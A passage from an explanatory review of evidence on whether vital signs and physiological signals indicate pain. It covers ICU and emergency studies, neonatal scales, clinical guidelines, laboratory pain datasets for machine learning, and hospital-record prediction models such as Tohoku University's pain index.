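Following the same patients also has a limit, because a patient who wakes and reports that turning hurts may have felt something different when turned four hours earlier, under more sedation. Arbour and Gélinas concluded that the findings were inconsistent and that clinicians should use vital signs only as a cue, when a ventilated or unconscious patient shows no behaviour to score.

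### Breathing rate, the best candidate

Respiratory rate has indicated pain somewhat better than the other vital signs. In the study of 55 patients, it rose by 29% during turning, compared with 12% for mean arterial pressure and 8% for heart rate. Arbour and colleagues then tested eight measurements in 45 patients with traumatic brain injury, again comparing turning with cuff inflation. Diastolic pressure, heart rate and oxygen saturation changed during the recordings, but in much the same way for both procedures. Only respiratory rate rose during turning and not during cuff inflation.

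Thirteen conscious patients in that study could say whether turning hurt. Those who said yes had larger rises in respiratory rate (a correlation of 0.74) and heart rate (0.68). Blood pressure rose by about the same amount in both groups. None of the measurements correlated with how strong the pain was, so even respiratory rate and heart rate could at most indicate whether a patient had pain.

Respiratory rate responded less in patients with reduced or no consciousness, for whom a nurse would most want to use it. It rose by an average of 9.9 breaths a minute in the 16 conscious patients and 2.5 in the 21 with reduced consciousness, but did not rise significantly in the eight unconscious patients. Eight patients are too few to rule out a response, and six of them were on infusions of propofol and fentanyl, which slows breathing. The researchers did the study partly because paralysed patients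 cannot show pain through behaviour, but they excluded anyone on neuromuscular blocking drugs.

Shahiri and colleagues examined only one ordinary vital sign, heart rate, in their Montreal study comparing suctioning with cuff inflation. Median heart rate rose from 78 to 82 beats a minute during suctioning, far below the 20% change they treat as clinically meaningful. Of the 18 patients who could self-report, 7 denied pain and the other 11 gave a median rating of 5 out of 10. Faster heart rates went with slightly lower pain ratings (a correlation of −0.39), but chance could explain a correlation of this size in so few people. The comparison used each patient's heart rate during suctioning rather than the change from rest. This makes a link with pain somewhat harder to detect, because two people with resting pulses of 60 and 95 can have the same pain.

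In 2023 Shahiri and Gélinas reviewed 30 studies, from 17 countries, of vital signs and pain in critically ill adults. Vital signs correlated weakly or not at all with self-reported pain and behavioural scores. Heart rate did not reach the 20% threshold in 90% of the studies. Respiratory rate rose by more than 25% during painful procedures in five studies, again making it the most responsive of the ordinary vital signs.

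However, a large rise is only the first of the two tests. Suctioning draws air out of the lungs and provokes coughing, and turning takes effort, so patients would probably breathe faster even if neither procedure hurt.

Gélinas led the development of CPOT and is an author of most of the intensive care studies described here, as well as of the 2023 review. Several of the findings come from a few Montreal hospitals that used similar protocols, so they are less independent than their number suggests, although this does not make the measurements less sound. Other research groups did the largest studies, with quite different patients.

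### Emergency patients who can speak

Emergency departments treat many patients, most of whom can report their pain. Daoust, Paquet and colleagues (2015), in *Vital Signs Are Not Associated with Self-Reported Acute Pain Intensity*, used the electronic records of 153,567 patients at two Quebec hospitals. They had noticed that staff tended to disbelieve patients who reported severe pain but had a normal pulse and blood pressure.

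Patients with severe pain (7 to 10) had heart rates 2.7 beats a minute higher, on average, than patients with mild pain (1 to 3). Their systolic pressure was 0.13 mm Hg higher. Some of these patients might have exaggerated their pain, so the researchers repeated the analysis in 13,691 people with fractures, dislocations or kidney stones, diagnoses that emergency physicians agreed were truly painful. The differences in this group were 1.3 beats a minute and 3.6 mm Hg. Leaving out patients with pacemakers or on beta-blockers changed the results little.

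Changes within a patient gave a clearer result. Some patients rated their pain twice, typically about three hours apart. The change in systolic pressure differed by 8.8 mm Hg between those whose pain fell from severe to mild and those whose pain got worse. Among patients with the truly painful diagnoses, it differed by 17.5 mm Hg, which a nurse would notice. The change in heart rate differed by only 2 to 3 beats a minute.

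Across many patients, blood pressure does tend to fall as pain eases, which Daoust and colleagues think explains why so many clinicians trust vital signs. But individuals varied so widely that the trend could not be used to tell whether a given patient's pain had changed. Some of the fall may also have been a side effect of the painkillers.

Another limit is that the study included only people who rated their pain at 1 or more, so it cannot show whether vital signs separate pain from no pain. Many of the patients had also presumably been in pain for hours before a nurse measured their vital signs, long enough for the early response to fade. The results are therefore a better guide to ongoing pain from a wound than to the sudden pain of being turned over in bed.

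The Quebec records did not include a comparison for breathing, but Larsson, Wennberg and Wibring (2025) made one in *Pain assessment and management of adult patients in the Swedish EMS*, using data from 86,477 alert patients whom ambulance crews had attended for pain or injury. Heart rate was not significantly associated with pain of 5 or more out of 10. The odds of pain at that level were 0.3% higher for each additional 1 mm Hg of systolic pressure and 12% higher for each additional breath a minute.

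The figure for breathing is easier to judge as a probability. Of the patients who gave a rating, 57% put their pain at 5 or more, and the median respiratory rate was 18. If a patient breathing 18 times a minute had that 57% chance, a similar patient breathing 23 times a minute would have a chance of about 71%. This is a real difference, but most patients' breathing rates did not differ by that much, since half were between 16 and 20 breaths a minute. Chest pain was also the most common reason for calling an ambulance, and heart failure and lung infections quicken breathing even without pain.

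Selection may also have biased the Swedish figures. Crews recorded a pain rating in only 22.5% of cases, and may have been more likely to ask patients who seemed to be in pain. Of the patients with a recorded rating, 51% received painkillers, compared with 21% of the rest.

### Why newborn scales include vital signs

The adult scales, CPOT and BPS, contain no vital signs, though both score the patient's tolerance of the ventilator. The revised Premature Infant Pain Profile (PIPP-R), which Bonnie Stevens and colleagues published in 2014, includes two: a rise in heart rate and a fall in oxygen saturation. An observer scores these and five other items from 0 to 3. Three are facial movements, namely a bulging brow, squeezed eyes and a deepened furrow beside the nose. The last two are the baby's gestational age and whether the baby was awake or asleep beforehand.

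The PIPP-R includes vital signs because the muted responses of very premature babies are hard to see on their faces, which tape and tubes may also cover. A scale based only on behaviour would tend to give the youngest babies the lowest scores. To compensate, the PIPP-R adds points for prematurity and for having been asleep, and counts physiological changes that do not depend on facial muscles.

When a baby's face does not move, the pain score can depend entirely on vital signs. In a made-up example, a nurse changes the nappy of a baby of 27 weeks' gestation who was sleeping quietly. The baby's face does not move, but heart rate rises by 16 beats a minute, which scores 2, and oxygen saturation falls by 4 percentage points, which scores 1. The revised scale adds points for gestational age and sleep only when a baby has responded in some way, so this baby now gets 3 more points for each. The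 total is 9 out of 21, which many units read as moderate pain. If the two vital signs had stayed steady, the total would have been 0.

Heart rate and oxygen saturation are harder to validate as pain items in newborns than in adults. Newborns cannot self-report, so strict criterion validation is impossible, and researchers instead compare painful with harmless procedures or one scale with another. The developers' validation work found higher PIPP-R totals during painful procedures than during harmless ones. That supports the scale as a whole, but the total can rise because of facial expression even if heart rate and oxygen saturation add only noise. Premature babies' oxygen saturation also often drops without a painful cause, when their immature breathing pauses.

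*The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* describes changes in heart rate and blood pressure as nonspecific and poorly sensitive signs of pain in children generally. There is no obvious reason why they would be more specific in premature babies. The argument for including these signs in a pain scale is that facial expression alone misses too much. This is reasonable for a scale that a nurse interprets, but less so for a program that uses heart rate without seeing the face.

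### What the guidelines conclude

Most intensive care units refer to the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) guideline, *Guidelines for the Prevention and Management of Pain, Agitation/Sedation, Delirium, Immobility*. In it, Devlin, Skrobik, Gélinas and colleagues (2018) state that heart rate, blood pressure, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and end-tidal carbon dioxide "are not valid indicators for pain in critically ill adults". They say staff should use these signs only as cues to begin a proper assessment, by self-report where possible and otherwise with the BPS or CPOT.

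SCCM's 2025 update of the guideline kept the earlier pain recommendations, according to its one-page summary, *Clinical Practice Guidelines for the Prevention and Management of Pain, Anxiety, Agitation/Sedation*. The new statements cover anxiety, agitation and sedation, delirium, immobility and sleep, as Setliff (2025) explains in *A Look Behind the PADIS Focused Update*.

The advice to treat vital signs as a cue for further assessment is easy to follow for most patients, but a nurse cannot carry out that assessment in a paralysed patient. The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia advises clinicians to use physiological signs when a child is sedated or paralysed and neither self-report nor behaviour is available, after considering other causes of those signs, such as emotional distress, low blood volume, fever and a build-up of carbon dioxide.

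Both guidelines rate the evidence as similarly poor, but they give different advice for when no better measure is available. The adult guideline's wording is less likely to create false confidence in vital signs, while the paediatric wording is more useful for assessing a paralysed patient, provided that staff do not take a steady pulse as evidence of comfort.

### What a single reading leaves out

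The true relationship between vital signs and pain could be stronger than the published correlations suggest, because the studies may have measured vital signs badly. Arbour and colleagues point out that in the earlier intensive care studies, researchers wrote down each vital sign once per assessment period, although a period could last several minutes and the monitor updates every second. If a patient's heart rate jumps from 82 to 104 as he rolls over and is back at 88 when the researcher looks at the monitor, the researcher records a rise of 6. A patient whose heart rate climbs slowly from 82 to 88 because of a fever has the same rise recorded.

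Arbour and colleagues connected a computer to the monitors and recorded continuously. Their correlations for respiratory rate and heart rate came from these recordings, but from only 13 patients. Shahiri and colleagues also recorded heart rate continuously and averaged it over the 15 seconds around its peak. This should have captured a brief jump, but they found no relationship between heart rate and pain. Results for heart rate remain inconsistent even with better recording.

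However, both studies averaged each recording before comparing it with pain. They did not examine how quickly a signal rose, how long it stayed high, or whether breathing changed before the pulse did. A program trained on continuous data could use these patterns, and could also compare each patient's readings with their own from an hour earlier. The Quebec results suggest that this is more informative than comparing them with other people's readings.

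## Laboratory experiments with induced pain

A program needs hundreds or thousands of recordings to learn patterns like these, and each must be labeled for whether the person was in pain. Reliable labels are scarce in intensive care, so most developers begin by inducing pain in healthy volunteers. Two-thirds of the 89 studies that Camacho-Navas and colleagues reviewed did this.

Fang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models*, give the practical reasons for inducing pain in the laboratory. Researchers can control the conditions strictly, recruit more people and repeat the same stimulus many times. They also know exactly when the stimulus began and how strong it was, and the volunteer can rate the pain. Fang and colleagues add that developers must still validate any system built this way in the patients it is meant for.

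### The main datasets

Many published models use one of a few shared datasets. All the datasets in this table come from healthy adult volunteers, and most also include video of the face.

| Dataset | Volunteers | Stimuli | Main body signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioVid | 90 | Heat on the arm at four levels, 20 times each, for 4 seconds | Electrocardiogram, skin conductance, muscle activity |
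| X-ITE | 134 | Heat and electric shocks, about 24,000 brief and 800 long | Electrocardiogram, skin conductance, muscle activity |
| SenseEmotion | 45 | Heat at three levels, 30 times each, for 4 seconds | As BioVid, plus breathing |
| PainMonit (experimental part) | 55 | Heat at several levels, 8 times each, for 10 seconds | As BioVid, plus finger pulse, breathing and temperature |
| AI4Pain | 65 | Electric shocks at two levels, 12 times each, for 10 seconds | Finger pulse, breathing, oxygen saturation, skin conductance |

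None of the five datasets includes blood pressure. Fang and colleagues list another that does, BP4D+, in which 140 adults put a hand in ice water.

AI4Pain is a yearly competition run from the University of Canberra. The 2024 dataset contained facial video and a light-based measure of blood flow in the brain. The 2025 dataset contained the four body signals in the table, and entrants had to distinguish between no pain, low pain and high pain. In 2026, they had to distinguish between no pain, forearm pain and hand pain.

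*Multimodal physiological sensing for the assessment of acute pain* (Fernandez Rojas, Hirachan and colleagues, 2023) describes the protocol used with an earlier group of 22 volunteers. The researchers raised the current until the volunteer called it painful, then until the volunteer could bear no more. They used these two settings for that person's low and high shocks. After a minute of rest, the volunteer received 10-second shocks in varying order, rated each one and rested for 40 seconds before the next. Volunteers rated the low shocks about 3.4 out of 10 on average and the high shocks about 8.5.

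### From a pulse signal to a pain label

*Multimodal BVP and Respiration for Automated Pain Recognition with Hankel-FCN* (Becchetti, Khan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a model that uses only two of the AI4Pain signals: blood volume pulse, measured by the light sensor on the finger, and the movement of the chest in breathing. Both are close to what a bedside monitor already records, so this model is a good one to follow step by step.

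The sensors take 100 readings a second, and the researchers cut the recording into 10-second windows of 1,000 readings per signal. Every volunteer contributes 12 windows each of no pain, low pain and high pain, for a total of 2,340 windows across all volunteers.

A filter then removes frequencies too low or too high to be a heartbeat or a breath. For breathing, it keeps those between 0.1 and 0.5 cycles a second, or 6 to 30 breaths a minute. This range suits a seated volunteer, but the filter would weaken the signal from a distressed patient breathing 35 times a minute, or from one breathing only 4 times a minute because of an opioid.

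Next, the researchers rescale each window to the same average and spread. This stops the network from relying on how strong a person's pulse is. It also discards a possible sign of pain, a smaller finger pulse, because small and large pulses look alike after rescaling unless their size changes within the window.

The fourth step arranges the readings in a grid called a Hankel matrix. Each column is a short stretch of the signal that starts slightly later than the one before. For example, the readings 3, 5, 4, 2, 1 become the columns (3, 5, 4), (5, 4, 2) and (4, 2, 1). With the settings the procedure selected most often for the pulse, a column spans 0.78 seconds, about one heartbeat, so the grid shows how the shape of the beat changes across the window.

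A neural network slides small filters along each grid and reduces each signal to a short list of numbers. It joins the two lists, computes a score for each of the three classes, and picks the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on labeled windows.

Other teams calculate the features themselves. In *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling*, Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues (2026) computed 115 features per window, including heart rate, breathing rate and the variation between heartbeats, and gave them to a set of decision trees. The trees outperformed both neural networks the team tried. A network trained on only 41 people can easily learn their individual quirks.

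### Testing on people the model has not met

Becchetti and colleagues used leave-one-subject-out testing, in which they trained the network on 64 of the 65 volunteers, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each volunteer. They also chose the network's settings using only the training volunteers.

The easier method is to shuffle all the windows and hold back a fifth of them for testing. About 29 of each volunteer's 36 windows would then be in the training data, and the network could learn how that person's pulse responds to a shock. Some test windows would also come from the same minute as training windows, a problem that *Take it Personally* (2026) describes in data on emotions. A hospital would use the program on a new patient, whose data would not have been used in training.

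This kind of error, data leakage, is common. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review that found various kinds of leakage in at least 294 papers from 17 disciplines. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) used voice recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease and found that splitting each person's recordings between training and test data raised the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.20.

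The effect on pain models may be smaller. A program that recognises a voice can infer whether the speaker has Parkinson's, because each speaker has only one label, but recognising an AI4Pain volunteer does not reveal the class, because every volunteer appears in all three. Hihn, Eisawy and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment*, gave their model some labelled windows from the test person, which a sedated patient could not supply, and tested it on that person's other windows. On BioVid, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 40.1% with five classes and hardly at all with two, which gives an idea of how much knowing the person helps.

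Leave-one-subject-out testing can still make a model look more accurate than it would be at the bedside. Even when they used no labelled windows from the person being tested, Hihn and colleagues rescaled that person's signals using all of the person's test windows, including the painful ones. A bedside program would have to assess pain before later readings were available.

### Current scores

*Efficient Pain Recognition via Respiration Signals* (Gkikas, Kyprakis and Tsiknakis, 2025) used only breathing data to recognize pain in the 2025 AI4Pain challenge. In *A Multimodal Autonomic Sensing Framework for Objective Assessment of Patient Responses* (Kong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a dentist touched the teeth of 49 dental patients with a very cold cotton pellet. Both studies report balanced accuracy, which is the share of cases classified correctly in each class, averaged across the classes.

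| Study and data | Signals | Classes (chance level) | Tested on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Becchetti and colleagues, AI4Pain | Pulse and breathing | None, low, high (33%) | Each person left out in turn | 67.1% |
| The same | Pulse alone | None, low, high (33%) | Each person left out in turn | 58.1% |
| The same | Breathing alone | None, low, high (33%) | Each person left out in turn | 52.7% |
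| Gkikas and colleagues, AI4Pain | Breathing alone | None, low, high (33%) | 12 validation volunteers | 67.3% |
| Kyprakis and colleagues, AI4Pain | All four | None, forearm, hand (33%) | 12 unseen volunteers | 49.1% |
| Hihn and colleagues, BioVid | Skin conductance and electrocardiogram | None, strongest heat (50%) | Each person left out in turn | 85.8% |
| The same | The same | None, weakest heat (50%) | Each person left out in turn | 61.3% |
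| The same | The same | None and four heat levels (20%) | Each person left out in turn | 35.5% |
| Hihn and colleagues, PainMonit | The same | None, strongest heat (50%) | Each person left out in turn | 90.5% |
| Kong and colleagues, dental patients | Skin conductance, heartbeat intervals, skin nerve activity | No response, any response (50%) | Each person left out in turn | 80.2% |
| The same | The same | None, mild, intense (33%) | Each person left out in turn | 60.0% |

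The two results for breathing alone, 52.7% and 67.3%, come from the same dataset and use the same three classes. Differences between the networks may explain part of the gap. But Gkikas and colleagues compared many designs and training lengths on the same 12 validation volunteers, and choosing the best of many results tends to overstate performance. The lower figure is therefore the safer estimate of how well pain can be classified from 10 seconds of breathing data.

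Small test groups add to the uncertainty. The model of Kyprakis and colleagues scored 54.9% on 12 validation volunteers and 49.1% on another 12. Accuracy also varies widely between people. In the November 2026 study, it averaged 67% with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so the model must have been little better than guessing for some volunteers.

### Skin conductance against heart and breathing

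Skin conductance is the most informative signal in most of these experiments, but intensive care monitors do not routinely measure it. Hihn and colleagues retrained their model on different pairs of signals from SenseEmotion to distinguish no heat from the strongest heat (chance 50%), testing it on each person in turn after training on the others. The model reached 82.4% with the electrocardiogram and skin conductance, but 64.6% with the electrocardiogram and breathing, the pair closest to routine vital signs. In the dental patients, removing skin conductance cut the two-class score from 80.2% to 66.5%.

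Fernandez Rojas and colleagues found the same order in their 22 volunteers. The same type of model scored 67.8% from skin conductance, 53.2% from the pulse and 46.2% from breathing, with three classes (chance 33%) and each person tested in turn by a model trained on the others.

However, models using pulse and breathing together can perform about as well as those using skin conductance. Becchetti and colleagues reached 67.1% from pulse and breathing, and they cite a model that reached 66.4% on AI4Pain from skin conductance alone, with the same three classes and leave-one-subject-out testing.

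Short windows also make pain harder to detect from heart and breathing signals. A volunteer breathing 12 times a minute takes two breaths in 10 seconds, too few to show a change in rhythm. In *Automatic detection of pain using machine learning*, Winslow, Kwasinski and colleagues (2022) used 60-second windows in a study of 41 volunteers, nearly all young men, who held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes. Their model used only the electrocardiogram, from which they also estimated breathing. It correctly classified 82% of windows as rest or pain when tested on each person after training on the others. Labeling every window "pain" would have been correct 55% of the time.

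This may partly explain why respiratory rate was the least responsive vital sign here but the most responsive in the bedside studies. The other likely reason is that suctioning and turning disturb breathing directly, while a shock to the hand does not.

### Detecting pain and grading it

Hihn and colleagues list 87.5% as the best leave-one-subject-out accuracy on BioVid for distinguishing no heat from the strongest heat. Papers usually compare results on this task, which is the easiest. Their own model's accuracy fell from 85.8% at the strongest level to 76.2%, 67.1% and 61.3% at the three weaker levels. On SenseEmotion, accuracy for the weakest heat was 52.5%, barely above chance (50%).

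The November 2026 model put about a third of windows in the wrong class and confused low pain with both no pain and high pain, even though the low and high shocks in the Canberra protocol differed by about five points. A nurse who has just given a painkiller wants to detect smaller changes, such as a fall in pain from 7 to 4.

The choice of measure can also make detection look better or worse than it is. Kyprakis and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.815 for detecting pain in either location. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a score with a maximum of 1. Two-thirds of their windows were painful, so a program that labelled every window painful would score 0.80. But their other figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 78%, while that program would have a specificity of zero.

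### From volunteers to sedated patients

A sedated patient may not be in pain even if their pulse and breathing change as a volunteer's do during an electric shock. The volunteers were awake, and strong stimuli nearly always hurt them. The training data contain no cases of strong nociception without pain, which happens under anaesthesia, so no program could have learned to tell the two apart from these data.

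BioVid labels each window with the temperature of the heat applied, and Hihn and colleagues acknowledge that their classes are stimulus levels, not reports of pain. In *Multimodal Detection of Pain and Anticipation Anxiety* (Peitzsch, Geary and colleagues, 2026), models generally predicted the level of stimulation better than the pain people reported. This is consistent with the models detecting nociception, but the researchers gave everyone the stimuli in the same order, so the models may also have picked up changes over the session.

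The stimuli are also much shorter than most pain in intensive care. Hihn and colleagues describe an experiment on X-ITE in which a model trained on brief heat was tested on recognising long heat from skin conductance. It scored 53.2% with two classes (chance 50%), and 59.6% when the researchers first selected the part of the signal that most resembled a brief stimulus. The direction of a signal's response can also reverse over time. Camacho-Navas and colleagues review an experiment in which stronger pain was associated with a smaller finger pulse at first and a larger one after a few minutes.

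Volunteers also differ physically from patients. The AI4Pain volunteers were 29 years old on average and took no regular medication. Peitzsch and colleagues excluded anyone with heart disease or on opioids or benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives. These rules are sensible for an experiment, but they leave the training data without examples of a pulse slowed by fentanyl or a finger pulse already reduced by a vasopressor.

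Expectation is harder to remove because volunteers know that the next shock is coming, and Fernandez Rojas and colleagues name anticipation as a possible confounder. In the November 2026 study, half of the no-pain windows came from the minute before the first shock and the other half from the end of rest periods. Becchetti and colleagues accept that their network may partly have learned to distinguish a calm minute from the middle of a series of shocks. A network that did only this would score well on the no-pain windows without detecting pain.

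Peitzsch and colleagues tried to measure anxiety as well as pain. They trained one set of models on the 10-second countdown before each stimulus and another on the stimulus itself. Both sets achieved AUROCs above 0.88 (guessing gives 0.5) when tested on each person in turn after training on the others, but only 20 of the 82 recruits remained after exclusions. The models only had to distinguish higher from lower levels of anxiety or pain, not anxiety from pain, so both sets could have relied on the same general arousal.

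The dental study has a better control. The dentist sometimes applied a clean pellet with no coolant, and some of the chilled teeth were dead, so the patient felt nothing. Patients went through much the same procedure and had similar expectations whether or not they felt anything. The model's 80.2% is therefore better evidence that the signals follow sensation. Even so, a mild response may not have been painful, and sudden cold is startling as well as painful.

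A stricter experiment would test whether a model can distinguish pain from a painless stress, such as breathlessness or a threat, that raises heart rate and skin conductance by the same amount. Clinicians need this distinction to decide whether to give a frightened patient on a ventilator an opioid or reassurance. None of the models in the table above was tested this way. BioVid includes a part in which researchers provoked emotions, which would allow a first attempt, although an emotion evoked in a laboratory may be much less arousing than the strongest heat a person can bear.

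Even if these methods were as accurate in patients as in the laboratory, most alarms could be false. Kong and colleagues report a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 85%. If 5% of assessments at rest involved pain, as the Kraków observations suggest, 1,000 assessments would produce about 38 correct alarms and 141 false ones.

### The laboratory as a first filter

These experiments are useful because their failures are informative. A volunteer sits still, wears well-placed sensors, takes no interfering drugs and receives a stimulus at a known moment. If a signal doesn't reveal strong pain under those conditions, developers have little reason to expect it to work better in a patient who has a fever and is on a vasopressor. On AI4Pain, oxygen saturation alone was close to chance, and no combination of signals distinguished forearm pain from hand pain well. The experiments showed this without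 putting patients at risk, though some volunteers had an uncomfortable hour.

Shared data also let teams compare methods fairly. Becchetti and colleagues, for instance, found that their Hankel matrix raised average accuracy from 62.6% to 67.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, whereas combining pulse with breathing clearly beat either signal alone. Such comparisons would be hard to make in a hospital study, where patients, drugs and procedures change.

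Experiments with volunteers can lead developers to reject useful signals. They would have rejected breathing, for example, if they had relied on 10-second windows alone. Success in volunteers shows only that a model is worth testing in patients, and some developers train on hospital patients from the start.

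## Prediction models built from hospital records

Intensive care units produce labelled data during routine care. Monitors store each patient's vital signs every minute and nurses enter a behavioural pain score several times a day, so a hospital can collect tens of thousands of examples without inflicting pain or attaching a new sensor. Researchers at Tohoku University Hospital in Sendai, Japan, collected such data from more than 10,000 patients. Kobayashi, Shiga and colleagues (2021) presented a first model in *Semi-automated tracking of pain in critical care patients using artificial intelligence*, and Kobayashi, Watanabe and colleagues (2023) presented an improved one in *Continuous visualization and validation of pain in critically ill patients*.

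Both papers start from 117,190 CPOT assessments, of which 3,925 (3.3%) scored 3 or more, the team's cutoff for pain. Earlier studies had found vital signs unreliable, but the researchers argued that those studies used readings from single moments, whereas a program can use a continuous recording.

### From an hour of readings to a pain index

Tohoku's nurses scored CPOT every eight hours and whenever they noticed obvious pain, and graded sedation on RASS at the same time. For each assessment, the team extracted the preceding hour of arterial blood pressure, heart rate and respiratory rate, at one reading a minute. Watanabe, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) give the fullest technical account of the first model in *Using Machine Learning for Estimating Patient's Pain*. They tried recordings of different lengths, in 15-minute steps, and got the best results with an hour.

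The 2021 model reduces each signal to two numbers, the sum of all its rises and the sum of all its falls. If heart rate goes 82, 90, 104, 96, 84, the rises add up to 22 and the falls to 20. The team rescaled these sums using the same patient's second hour in intensive care, because some people's signals always vary more than others'. The sums measure how much a signal changes but not its level, so both are zero whether heart rate stays at 125 or at 70 for the whole hour.

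The 2023 model measures how far each signal departs from the patient's own baseline. The program searches for a stable hour after admission to use as the baseline. It divides the hour into three parts and checks that the parts do not differ significantly and that the signal varies little. If the hour fails, the program moves 20 minutes later and repeats the checks. It then calculates the area between the signal and the baseline during the hour before each assessment.

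Because the index is an area, a short, large rise can add about as much to it as a long, small one. If the man in intensive care has a pulse 22 beats above baseline for three minutes while nurses turn him, the index rises by 66 beat-minutes, about the same as if his pulse were one beat above baseline for the whole hour. The index is therefore better suited to lasting pain than to the pain of a procedure. The baseline may also cause problems, because a patient can be in pain during a stable hour. If a patient's wound hurts steadily from admission, the program will treat the accompanying vital signs as normal.

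Both models add the patient's sex, age group and latest RASS score, and pass everything to a random forest. This is a set of decision trees that each sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether RASS is above 0. The forest averages the trees' outputs. Tohoku's forest had only 17 trees, each up to 14 questions deep. The team calls the result the pain index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is meant as the probability that a nurse would score the patient 3 or more.

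Painful cases were so rare that a random forest could have done well in training by nearly always predicting "no pain". Watanabe and colleagues therefore used the ADASYN algorithm to create artificial painful cases by blending real ones, mostly those hardest to distinguish from painless cases. They added the artificial cases only to the training data and tested the model on real assessments.

The 2021 model reached an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.787 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The 2023 model reached 0.903. Both figures are higher than the models' typical results. The 0.853 was the best of ten runs with different random divisions of the data, which averaged 0.82, and the 2023 model averaged 0.873 over ten runs. The averages improved by about as much as the higher figures did, so measuring departures from a baseline seems to help.

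### What happens in 1,000 assessments

The 2023 paper reports a sensitivity of 73.0% and a specificity of 94.5% for the new model, compared with 64.8% and 88.2% for the old one. The table applies these figures to 1,000 assessments, 33 of them with pain, which is the same proportion as in the full set of records.

| | Painful cases flagged | Painful cases missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | Positive predictive value in the paper |
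| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 model | 21 | 12 | 114 | 16% | 11.0% |
| 2023 model | 24 | 9 | 53 | 31% | 28.0% |
| A program that never flags pain | 0 | 33 | 0 | – | – |

The new model catches slightly more pain with fewer than half the false alarms. Even so, more than two-thirds of its alarms are false.

The calculated shares of correct alarms are higher than the published ones, probably because pain was rarer in the test data than in the full records. A positive predictive value of 28.0% fits the other 2023 figures only if about 2.8% of the test assessments showed pain. For the 2021 model, the same calculation gives 2.2%, which matches the share Watanabe and colleagues report. They had to discard every patient without stored vital signs and every assessment with fewer than 54 usable minutes in the preceding hour. That left 5,548 patients and 41,560 assessments, little more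 than a third of the original 117,190. Of the remaining assessments, 919 showed pain.

Tohoku University announced in a 2023 press release, *自分の意思を伝えることのできない重症患者の痛みを人工知能で可視化することに成功*, that the new index shows pain with over 90% accuracy. It based this claim on the model's AUROC of about 0.90, which is not a percentage of correct answers. The model is right in 94% of assessments, but a program that never flagged pain would be right in 97%.

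A ten-bed unit that checked the index once an hour would make 240 checks a day. At the rates in the table, staff would get about 6 correct alarms and 13 false ones. The real ratio would probably be worse, because Tohoku's nurses made extra assessments when they saw pain, and pain would be rarer at fixed hourly checks. Nurses could still handle this many alarms if each one only required them to score the patient at the bedside. The index would also miss about nine cases of pain a day, which is a bigger concern because staff who trusted it might look less often at patients whose index was low.

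Some of the false alarms may have been responses to real pain. The team counted a CPOT score of 2 as painless, although *The Critical Care Pain Observation Tool for Families (CPOT-Fam)* classifies 2 as pain that needs treatment. The index also tended to rise with the CPOT score, so many false alarms may have come from patients just below the cutoff.

### What the nurses' scores measure

According to Tohoku's press release, most intensive care patients have severe pain even at rest, yet nurses recorded a score of 3 or more in only 3.3% of the university's assessments. The 2021 paper cites an earlier finding that 33% of intubated patients have pain at rest. A patient can have severe pain at some point and still score 0 at most checks, and good pain relief would lower the scores further. But part of the gap may be pain that the nurses missed, which would be labeled "no pain" in the training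 data.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic prediction model for early postoperative pain based on generalized estimating equations*, studied 373 surgical patients in intensive care at West China Hospital in Chengdu. Half an hour after removal of the breathing tube, 48.5% had pain of 3 or more out of 10, mostly by their own rating. This is far higher than Tohoku's 3.3%, but the figures are not directly comparable because these patients had just had surgery and the scale is different. Still, a CPOT score of 3 is clearly a much stricter test for pain than asking patients.

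RASS contributed more to the 2021 model's predictions than any other input and, like CPOT, it is a nurse's judgement of behaviour. The two scales overlap because a patient who pulls at his tubes gets 2 points for movement on CPOT and a high RASS score for agitation, usually from the same nurse at the same moment. The model can therefore predict many high CPOT scores from agitation, whatever its cause. The Tohoku team came close to saying this in 2023, when it suggested that the index could also warn of falls and of patients pulling out their breathing tubes.

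RASS is a more serious problem at the other end of the scale. Deeply sedated patients tend to get low CPOT scores, so a model trained on those scores will tend to give them a low index. If the man in intensive care went from a RASS score of −1 to −4 while his pulse and blood pressure stayed the same, his index would probably fall. Neither Kobayashi paper gives the accuracy of a model without RASS, so it is unclear how much of the AUROC comes from vital signs. Watanabe and colleagues say the largest practical obstacle to using the system is that a nurse must enter RASS, and they plan to estimate it from heart rate or leave it out.

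The nurses could also see the monitor, and a nurse who notices a pulse of 120 may look harder for a frown. In *Event-Aligned Analysis of Multi-Rater Pain Assessments Using Continuous Wearable Physiology*, Farahani, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) present evidence that the choice of rater matters. They recorded 24 people during spinal pain procedures in California while the patients, nurses and clinicians each rated the pain. Patients and clinicians disagreed most about how pain had changed. Heart rate tended to rise in the 15 seconds before clinicians reported an increase in pain, but tended to fall before patients reported one.

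Farahani and colleagues call this result exploratory. Each group of raters contributed fewer than 50 increases, all from 12 patients, and movement or the timing of drugs could explain the pattern. If the result is confirmed, a model trained on clinicians' ratings could score well by predicting when clinicians think a patient is in pain, even when the patient disagrees.

Watanabe and colleagues concede much of this, writing that CPOT scores depend on who does the scoring, that no other label exists for patients who cannot express themselves, and that the model may therefore estimate pain incorrectly. To support the model, they compare its output with the notes of three patients over 24 hours. In one patient, it indicated pain during hours when the nurses had recorded none, and the notes for those hours describe sudden waking, a surge in blood pressure and faster ventilation. The researchers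 interpret these as signs of pain that the nurses missed, but a patient waking from sedation can show all of them without being in pain.

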